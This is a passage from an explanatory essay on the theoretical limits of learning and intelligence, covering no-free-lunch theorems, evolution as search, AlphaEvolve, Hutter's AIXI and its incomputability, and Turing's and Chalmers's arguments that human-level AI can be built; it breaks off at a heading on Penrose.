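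In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take this into account by proposing epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. They define it using the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a given computing budget. The information in the model counts as structure, and the rest of the description counts as noise for that observer. Pseudorandom output and very repetitive text both have almost no epiplexity. The area between a neural network's error curve during training and its final error gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

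By this measure, limited observers can sometimes find more structure in data than the process that generated them contains. One of the paper's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computation could predict the grid by running the rules. A limited observer does better to learn about the "gliders" and other shapes that move around the grid, which are not part of the rules. Practical learning therefore assumes that the world contains regularities a learner can find with the computation it has, which is more specific than assuming that the world is simple. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity tracks how well models carry over to new tasks, but note that it doesn't guarantee this for any particular task.

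### What the theorem still forbids

One part of the no-free-lunch result does not depend on averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say, roughly, that every learner that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. In the bus example, if the unseen cases are OOL, Rain gets all three wrong and Contrary gets all three right. Putnam's diagonal argument is another instance, for sequences. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, for any learner whose sample covers at most half the possible inputs, there is a problem on which its expected error exceeds a quarter, though some other learner makes no errors.

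So every learner has an inductive bias, which makes it fail on some learnable problems. This is a limit on learning, in the terms of the first section. A new learner might succeed on those problems, but it will fail on others.

Many standard learning methods need assumptions as well as data. A Bayesian learner, for instance, has no defined output without a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that such methods can be justified relative to the user's assumptions. On this view, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation because it provably does nearly as well as the best of the models the user supplies. The user still has to defend the choice of models, which may depend on further assumptions that need defending in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress is a problem, but scientists do at least argue about such local assumptions in practice.

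None of this conflicts with general intelligence as broad as a human's, which does not require learning everything. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects to the uniform assumption because it would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience. Critics of AGI still cite the theorems, however.

### Searching for a hundred bases

Natural selection also works like a search method, in which genomes are the candidates and each genome's score depends on how well the organisms carrying it reproduce. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, discuss a sharper version of the search theorem that helps to show when such a search can succeed. All search methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's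 scores among the candidates always gives a problem that is also in the set.

Suppose exactly one DNA sequence of 100 bases is useful and the rest are equally useless. Each base is one of four, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The useful one could be any of them, and shuffling the scores only changes which sequence is useful, so this set of problems is closed under permutation. No method does better on average than trying the sequences one by one, which takes about 8 × 10⁵⁹ attempts.

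Now suppose that each correct base improves the score separately. A searcher can start from any sequence and change one base at a time, keeping the changes that help. With 100 positions and three alternatives at each, there are at most 300 changes to try. Mutations are not so orderly, but random single changes would still reach the target after about 1,500 tries on average, starting from a typical random sequence. The number of candidates is the same as before, but shuffling the scores would now destroy the pattern that similar sequences have similar scores, so the theorem no longer applies.

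The second search is easy because of an assumption about the scores that is too generous for real evolution. Evolution has no fixed target, and the effect of one base usually depends on many others. Evolution's problems presumably lie between these extremes.

### The Avida experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported a test that did not score organisms by their resemblance to a target. They used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of one ancestor. The ancestor had 50 instructions, each one of 26 possible types. Fifteen were for copying itself, and the other 35 did nothing.

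An organism ran faster if it could perform certain logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, which takes two strings and outputs 1 wherever they match and 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU needs at least five nand operations, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. In the standard environment, the simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, EQU multiplied it by 32, and six other functions gave increases in between. An organism got nothing for EQU if even one of the 32 bits was wrong.

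| Functions the researchers rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with a reward for EQU alone failed even though they produced more genomes, about 21.5 million each on average against 12.2 million in the standard environment. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions. EQU evolved in the standard environment because selection there preserved simpler functions, whose parts later became parts of EQU. In one closely studied population, EQU depended on 35 instructions, and 22 of these were also necessary for simpler functions.

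No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. The researchers removed the rewards for each simpler function and each pair of them in turn, and at least one of ten populations still evolved EQU each time. Fitness also did not rise at every step. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

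Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding useful stepping stones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such stepping stones, and that EQU never evolved without them. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether selection can build complex features at all. But the researchers chose the rewards and the instruction set, and began with an organism that could already reproduce, so the experiment cannot establish how often a comparable series of steps occurs in nature, for instance from simple nervous systems to human intelligence.

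### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave a general theory of what evolution could find in a reasonable time in his 2009 paper *Evolvability*. In his model, an organism meets many different conditions and has a response to each, such as whether to make a certain protein. There is an ideal response to every condition. The organism's performance is its average score over the conditions, with +1 for an ideal response and −1 for any other. Each generation then goes as follows:

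1. The current organism produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant meets a limited sample of conditions, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. If some mutants are clearly better than the current organism, one of them replaces it.
4. If none is, a mutant with about the same performance may replace it.

A class of ideal behaviours is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance for every behaviour in the class and the numbers of mutants, samples and generations grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Valiant showed that rules of the form "respond only if signals A, C and F are all present" are evolvable if all combinations of signals are equally common.

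Selection depends on an organism's average performance, so evolution receives very little information, and none about which responses were wrong. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the classes that can evolve under this limit are exactly those that a learner could learn from "correlational statistical queries". Such a learner can propose a candidate rule and find out roughly how well it correlates with the true rule, but it never sees an individual example.

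This kind of learner cannot learn parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the signals in a hidden subset are on. Suppose there are 100 signals, every combination is equally likely, and the hidden subset contains 50 of them. An organism that responds to the parity of 49 of the right signals agrees with the ideal in exactly half of all conditions, the same as one that ignores every signal. Selection therefore cannot favour partial progress towards the full set of 50.

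This holds for cleverer candidates too. The squares of a candidate's correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of 1 per cent or more with at most 10,000 of them. A test that detects correlations down to 1 per cent therefore eliminates at most 10,000 possibilities when it finds nothing. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities, so finding the right one can take around 10²⁶ tests.

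The same problem is easy for a learner that sees individual examples. Each example gives one equation about which signals belong to the subset, and a little over 100 random examples are normally enough to identify the whole subset with school algebra. The obstacle is an algorithmic limit of evolution, and it doesn't apply to the organisms that evolution produces. People can solve a large parity problem on paper, even though evolution could not feasibly build in the answer.

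Feldman's theorem describes how the resources needed to evolve a parity function grow with its size, so small parity functions can still evolve. One of Avida's simpler functions, XOR, gives the parity of each pair of bits, and the closely studied population evolved it. EQU gives the opposite output to XOR for every pair.

### How long the search takes

Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues asked in 2014 how the time to find a new biological function grows with the length of the gene. In many of their models it grows exponentially, even when selection guides the population over a broad region around the target, because a broad region can still be a negligible fraction of all possible sequences. Suppose that selection helps only once a sequence matches the target in at least half of its positions. About one in 15 million random sequences of 100 bases meets this condition, but only about one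 in 10⁶⁴ random sequences of 1,000 bases does.

They also described a way round the problem. If gene duplication or a similar process keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence that is only a few changes from the target, most attempts can fail and the search still succeeds. Suppose a copy of 1,000 bases needs three particular changes. Three random changes will be the right ones about once in 4.5 billion attempts, which is within reach of a large population of bacteria. Doubling the length makes success only eight times less likely. The argument assumes that useful new genes lie close to existing ones.

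Artem Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* considered the more modest goal of reaching a local peak, a genome that no single mutation improves. Biologists had usually assumed that populations soon reach one. Kaznatcheev proved that on some fitness landscapes this takes an exponentially long time. This can happen even when the landscape has only one peak and an uphill path leads to it from everywhere, if the population adopts one beneficial mutation after another. He also showed that no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly on every landscape of a more rugged kind, assuming a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP.

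These are worst-case results, and Kaznatcheev left it as an empirical question how common such landscapes are in nature. He did point out that they fit long-running experiments in which the fitness of bacteria keeps rising with no sign of a ceiling. Even on a hard landscape, a population can produce something remarkable without reaching a peak, and human intelligence need not be the best solution to any problem. The theorems also don't determine how much computation evolution used, because they describe how the computation required grows and give no total for the history of life.

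### Program search with a trained model

Engineers who use evolution to write software also need good assumptions, because most random changes to a program break it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, replaces random mutation with a large language model that proposes changes to the code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the workflow. A human programmer supplies a first working program, instructions that draw on expert knowledge, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The system then samples earlier programs from a database, includes them in a prompt to the language model, and compiles and scores the model's new versions. It adds only correct, high-scoring programs to the database and deliberately keeps some variety among them.

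The evaluator has to be reliable and use little compute, so the method suits problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. One such problem, from *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for a solution, rather than the solution itself. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, then only has to produce a good search strategy, which a computer can run many times using little compute.

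The Zarankiewicz paper notes that AlphaEvolve needs no training on the problem in question, but its language model has been trained extensively on other material, including human-written code. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes such models as mutation operators with domain knowledge. In terms of Wolpert and Macready's formula, this training makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of program that solve real problems. The search also starts close to programs that already work, much as in Chatterjee's models with gene duplication.

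Language models still make many mistakes, and the lectures give this as a reason for not simply asking one for a finished algorithm. AlphaEvolve's evaluator removes the proposals that fail, and the scores shape the next round. AlphaEvolve is a poor guide to what evolution could do from scratch, because its proposals draw on a language model's knowledge of what tends to work, while biological mutation isn't informed by anything comparable.

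Several successors add to the language model's contribution. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can be the bottleneck in broader scientific fields, and its system, DeepEvolve, adds a research stage before writing code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a good balance of quality and cost with open-weight models. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the language models work as persistent agents that design and run their own experiments during the search.

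## From 2000: AIXI, an optimal agent that no computer can run

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on the data it predicts, but most intelligent behaviour affects what the agent observes next. A driver who turns the wheel, for example, changes what she sees. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended universal prediction to such agents. Hutter called the model AIξ, after the Greek letter xi, and later AIXI.

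### Prediction combined with planning

An agent in Hutter's model interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifespan of m cycles. Chess, poker and driving a car all fit this scheme. In chess, for example, the observation can be the position on the board and the reward can be 1 for a win.

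If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, it could find the best action with expectimax, a standard planning method. The agent considers each possible action, then each percept that might follow, then each possible next action, and so on to the end of its lifespan. It averages over percepts, because the environment determines them, and takes the maximum over actions, because it chooses them itself.

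A general agent doesn't know the environment in advance. AIXI therefore fills the gap with Solomonoff's weighted vote, using programs that read actions and print percepts. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives a rule for the action in cycle k that amounts to

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ over eₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

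where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over all programs q that print e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- a, e and r are an action, a percept and a reward, and the subscript is the number of the cycle.
- ξ is the total weight of the programs that fit one complete history, made up of everything that has happened so far and one imagined future. As before, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
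- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the reward that the agent would collect in that future.
- Each Σ adds up the results over all possible percepts, and each max picks the best action given everything up to that point.
- The argmax at the front picks the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives the actual percept and repeats the whole calculation.

Suppose that an agent can pull a left or a right lever in each cycle, and that only two environment programs exist.

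| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 |

A has twice the weight of B, so the agent gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. A single pull of the left lever is worth 0.5, and one of the right lever is worth 1/3 on average. But pulling the right lever once also shows which program is true, which the agent can use in every later cycle.

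| Cycles left | Expected reward, always left | Expected reward, right first and then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

With three or more cycles left, AIXI tries the right lever. It needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because its planning already accounts for the value of information.

The formula leaves one significant choice open, the lifespan m. Hutter suggested that a very large number with a short description, such as 2^(2^16) cycles, might work. He also considered weighting rewards so that an agent of age k looks about k cycles ahead, which he thought resembled the way people plan.

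The bound on prediction errors in Solomonoff induction carries over to AIXI, but only for the history that actually happens. An agent that always pulls the left of two levers will predict its rewards perfectly and learn nothing about the right one. There is also no useful bound on lost reward that depends only on the environment's complexity. For example, in one environment, pulling the left lever first leads to a reward of 1 forever and pulling the right lever first leads to 0 forever. In another, the levers are reversed. Both environments are simple, but every agent that picks one lever first does as badly as possible in one of them.

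### A score for intelligence

In 2007 Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so every computable environment has some weight and simpler ones have more.

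If the two lever programs were the only environments and the lifespan were very long, an agent that always pulled left would score 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 3/16. One that always pulled right would score 1/8. An agent that tried the right lever once and then kept to the better one would score almost 1/4.

AIXI has the highest possible score because its formula maximises the same weighted sum, and an agent built to minimise reward has the lowest. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because the sum includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, whatever the agent does.

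Although AIXI is incomputable, a computable agent can provably come as close to its score as anyone likes. If distant rewards count for little, a lookup table of AIXI's actions in the first few cycles is enough. But even with only two possible percepts per cycle, a table for 100 cycles would need about 10³⁰ entries, and nobody knows how to fill it in.

### AIXItl and its cost

A natural way to make AIXI computable is to limit the length and running time of the environment programs in the sum. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, went further for two reasons. First, the agent would still have to plan through every possible future, and with 30 actions and 30 percepts in each cycle, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ futures only ten cycles long. Second, the agent would be guaranteed to outperform only agents that plan by the same brute force, which play chess very poorly.

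His alternative, AIXItl, searches among complete agents instead of environments. The letters t and l stand for a limit on computing time per cycle and a limit on program length. Each candidate program has to output an action together with a claim about how much reward it will collect. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through every string up to a certain length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward.
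2. Discard any of the proven programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a claim of 0.
4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.

Without the proofs, a worthless program could be selected in every cycle by outputting an enormous reward estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. AIXItl never overestimates its own reward either. Its code is short, but its running time per cycle is on the order of t × 2^l, since there are about 2^l programs to run.

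A 100-bit program takes up less than 13 bytes, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs, as many as there are settings of the hundred switches in the first section. Trying each program once, at 10¹⁸ programs a second, would take about 40,000 years and produce one action. The smallest programs that play chess take up a few hundred bytes, and there are more than 10⁷²² programs of 300 bytes.

The search for proofs takes even longer. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, and the setup time doubles with each extra bit of proof. Even for proofs of 1,000 bits, which would be very short, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check.

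For fixed l and t this is a hardware limit, but the computation required grows exponentially with l, so the method also has an algorithmic limit. Neither limit implies that every capable agent must need this much computation. The factor 2^l comes from trying every program, and Hutter proposed replacing this enumeration with heuristic search, genetic algorithms or better theorem provers. He expected the factor to be very hard to remove without losing universality, but an engineer who wants an agent of human breadth can give that up.

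Hutter acknowledges another weakness in AIXItl's guarantee. AIXItl may do worse than a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions with a provable estimate of future reward. Most human skill seems to lack this kind of justification; a good cyclist, for example, could not prove a lower bound on her chance of staying upright.

### Degrees of incomputability

In 2000, Hutter described AIXI's output as "only asymptotically computable", meaning limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the output is not limit-computable in general.

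No program computes AIXI, whichever reference machine defines the program lengths. To prove this, suppose a program did. Then we could build an environment that runs the same program alongside the agent and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. This environment is computable, so it has some weight in AIXI's mixture. AIXI would match the program and receive no reward, so its expected reward from continuing would fall to almost nothing. At some point a different action would have a higher expected reward, and AIXI would take it, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions. The argument resembles Putnam's, but uses an environment that withholds reward instead of a sequence that defeats predictions.

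Limit-computability is a weaker requirement than computability. Leike and Hutter compare it to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. AIXI can fail even this requirement.

One reason is that two actions can be equally good. With two cycles left in the lever example, both plans are worth exactly 1.00. A procedure that estimates the two values ever more closely may put left slightly ahead, then right, then left again, and never settle on an action. Either lever would do, but the procedure can't determine that the values are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss avoids the problem, because it can keep its current choice until another looks better by a clear margin.

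The other reason is that some environments end. Some programs in the mixture stop printing, as in Solomonoff's case, which is naturally read as the end of the agent's world. Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counted only the rewards in histories that continue forever, and finding out which ones do is harder than the halting problem. The definition also leads to odd choices. The agent would choose a reward of 0.01 in a world that then continues forever without further reward over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. Leike and Hutter replaced this definition with one that counts every reward received.

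With both changes, a near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable on any reference machine, even if the permitted loss shrinks towards zero over time. The proof that AIXI can lie beyond limit-computability covers only the 2005 definition with an infinite horizon on specially constructed reference machines, which is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Leike and Hutter (2017) use the new definition throughout *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. They do not prove that exact AIXI lies beyond limit-computability under that definition, although their upper bound is one level above limit-computability.

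These results mean that no computer, however fast and however large its memory, can run AIXI if it has to finish computing before it acts. So the common description of AIXI as what an agent would do "given infinite compute" doesn't mean that a powerful enough computer could run it. Such a computer could run AIXItl with any limits, or stop an anytime procedure at a deadline without knowing whether the answer would have changed. Unlimited computation makes chess trivial because the rules define the task exactly, but Hutter notes that it doesn't make driving or surviving in nature trivial. He offers AIXI as an exact definition for tasks like these.

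A machine that could complete infinitely many steps before acting could solve the halting problem by running a program forever and checking whether it ever stopped. That would be enough for the near-optimal version under the new definition. It might not be enough for the 2005 version, because on some reference machines even near-optimal action requires answers to harder questions, comparable to whether a program halts on every possible input. AIXI's incomputability is therefore an algorithmic limit, and making computers faster will never produce one that can run it.

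### Reference machines that ruin the agent

Solomonoff's predictor depends on the choice of reference machine, but a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors, because the predictor always receives the true bit and corrects its weights. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection against a bad choice.

Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable way of behaving, such as always pulling the left lever. They define a punishing environment that is identical to the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent keeps to that behaviour, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They choose a reference machine that gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

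If ε = 0.1 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the punishing environment has a probability of 10/11, so any departure from the left lever is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Staying with the left lever is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries the right lever, even if that lever would give a reward of 1 every time. More experience doesn't change the probability of 10/11, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions for an agent that only pulls left. AIXI abandons the prescribed behaviour only if it expects less than ε from continuing.

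The same method yields reference machines on which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence. An AIXI built on one machine can also score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. In one of the paper's examples, an agent receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior keeps it to a behaviour that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

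The dogmatic machine need not differ greatly from an ordinary one by the usual test, which is how many extra bits one machine needs to simulate the other. With ε = 0.1, it can run any program written for the original machine with only 4 extra bits. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the original takes roughly as many extra bits as a description of the original machine and the prescribed behaviour.

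A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifespan of m cycles and two possible actions. On this reference machine, every program begins with m arbitrary bits. In each cycle, the next of these bits determines whether the machine passes on the agent's action or swaps it for the other one. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any series of actions. Every way of behaving therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. This machine is more obviously artificial, because it must be built for a particular lifespan and has no programs of m bits or fewer.

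Hutter had also proved AIXI to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent has this property over all computable environments. Their proof compares an agent with any other that behaves differently, and takes a situation in which the two first choose different actions. Some environment leads to this situation and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the first agent's action is chosen, and 0 forever otherwise. The second agent does worse there. The environment stores only one short history and one action, so it is computable even if the first agent is not. An agent that always does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal too. The result resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't average over environments, so it doesn't depend on weighting them equally.

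The obvious reply is to exclude artificial machines, which requires an accepted definition of a natural one, and nobody has found one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the stable ranking he needed doesn't exist. If we instead require a machine to be close to some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard.

Another remedy is to add exploration. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp sometimes acts to gain information even when another action has a higher expected reward under its prior. In any computable environment, its average shortfall from the best possible future reward goes to zero, whatever the reference machine. But the best possible reward is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters. It also has to try actions that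 it has good reason to think are dangerous or will lose it a lot of reward. These difficulties largely disappear in environments where an agent can recover from every mistake, and Leike and Hutter cite a result that, with a growing horizon, Bayesian agents eventually act optimally in a simple class of such environments. Where mistakes can be fatal, an agent needs a prior that already suits its environment, including some idea of which experiments it can survive.

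### What approximations have achieved

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can only serve as an ideal, but add that it has inspired some impressive applications. They cite one, a program that Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published in 2011. It keeps AIXI's structure of a weighted vote followed by planning, but replaces each part with a method that needs less computation.

It replaces the set of all programs with trees of limited depth, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. A tree of depth five or less can have 458,330 shapes, and the number roughly squares with each further level. A data-compression technique called context-tree weighting nevertheless computes the exact weighted average of all the trees' predictions by updating only a few numbers per bit. To plan, the program samples a limited number of possible futures at random, which is why it is called a Monte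 Carlo approximation.

The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, from rewards alone and without being given the rules. Its Pac-Man play improved with experience but remained below the best possible. This was an achievement for its time, but it required giving up universality, because trees of limited depth can represent only the laws "of finite span" that Carnap had wanted to keep to.

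In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks, including the transformers used in language models, to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated training data by running random programs on universal machines, and the networks learned to predict the output. A network that did this perfectly would reproduce a version of Solomonoff's predictor with limits on time and memory. The networks learned useful general strategies, and larger ones generally did better. The experiments tested prediction, not planning, and Putnam's argument applies to the trained networks as it does to every computable predictor.

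### An agent outside its world

AIXI also assumes that the agent stands outside the physical world and affects it only through a fixed channel, which no amount of computation would make true. Under this assumption, nothing that happens in the environment can change the rule AIXI uses to choose its actions. Descartes described the mind in a similar way, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the original agent a "Cartesian dualist".

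Every real agent, human or machine, is part of its environment. A robot's processor draws power from the same battery as its wheels, but AIXItl runs its whole list of programs in every cycle and has no action that would make it compute less. A blow to the head can change how a person makes decisions. AIXI can assign weight to programs in which rewards stop after a certain action, but its plans always assume that it will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle.

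*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's guarantees about learning may not apply if the environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI's mixture covers a very large class of environments, but AIXI itself is too hard to compute to belong to that class. An environment that contains one may therefore fall outside the first agent's mixture. Bounded agents face a similar problem. AIXItl takes about 2^l times as long per cycle as any program on its list, so none of those programs has time to simulate a copy of AIXItl step by step.

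In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed one repair, a class of environments that contains the agents who reason about it. It relies on an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the repair makes the theory no less computable than Solomonoff's predictions, but a real computer still couldn't run it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses the same problem and proposes a framework for learning among several agents.

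*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines a more direct repair called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. Joint AIXI instead applies a universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it also predicts its own actions. An action then also counts as evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Some of the paper's results are favourable to joint AIXI and others are not.

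## The argument from brains to intelligent machines

No computer can run AIXI, but intelligent agents exist, and they consist of ordinary matter. Many people conclude from this that a machine could be as intelligent as a person. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a physical system, the brain and the body it controls.
2. A computer can reproduce physical processes of this kind closely enough to behave as intelligently as a person.
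3. So some program would give a computer human-level intelligence.

Unlike the theory of AIXI, this argument needs no formal definition of intelligence, because it starts from an example.

### From Turing to Chalmers

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) supplied most of the parts of this argument. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether some imaginable digital computer could do well in the imitation game, where an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between definite states.

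Turing acknowledged that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine. A small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what a neuron does next. To show that a digital computer could still imitate such a system, he used the example of the differential analyser, which calculated with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value a differential analyser would type for π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a computer would not have to predict what a particular brain will do next, as long as it did the sort of thing that a brain does.

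Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. Sixty years later, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated one explicitly. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and his "emulation argument" runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
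4. So there will be AI before long, unless a "defeater" intervenes.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. The defeaters are disasters, a lack of inclination and deliberate prevention.

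Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so they can also simulate any machine made of those processes. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. The third premise is nearly true by definition if behaviour is the measure of intelligence. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind or intelligence. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside by stipulating that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave.

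He takes one remaining objection more seriously: that something non-physical affects what brains do and that no machine can emulate it. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for this version of it. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Chalmers adds a shorter argument from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history that nobody could duplicate. This reply raises questions about selection effects and the resources evolution used.

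### Four meanings of "buildable"

Chalmers's conclusion is a forecast, but the three-line argument at the start of this section supports only a much weaker claim. Someone who says that human-level intelligence can be built may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What it would take to establish it |
|---|---|
| Physically possible: some arrangement of matter has it | Premise 1, since brains are such arrangements |
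| Possible on a digital computer: some program has it | Premises 1 and 2 together |
| Affordable: people could pay for the time, memory and energy | An estimate of the cost, which neither premise gives |
| Findable: engineers could work out the design | A method of search or of copying, which neither premise gives |

The claim that a digital computer could do something is weak if it assumes unlimited memory and time. If an interrogator types 1,000 characters during a conversation, from a set of 30, the number of possible inputs is finite, at about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. A simple program could therefore pass for a person by looking up its replies in a table that held a sensible one for every stage of every conversation, but nobody could store the table or fill it in.

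The microphysical route in Chalmers's second premise has a similar problem. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one second of brain activity would therefore take about 10⁴¹ updates of single atoms. A computer making 10¹⁸ updates a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years, even with most of the quantum mechanics left out.

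A practical emulation has to work at a coarser level, perhaps with one small program for each neuron. Its builders then need to know which details of a neuron matter, and they can't work that out from the claim that physics is computable. Chalmers himself thought the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

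### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

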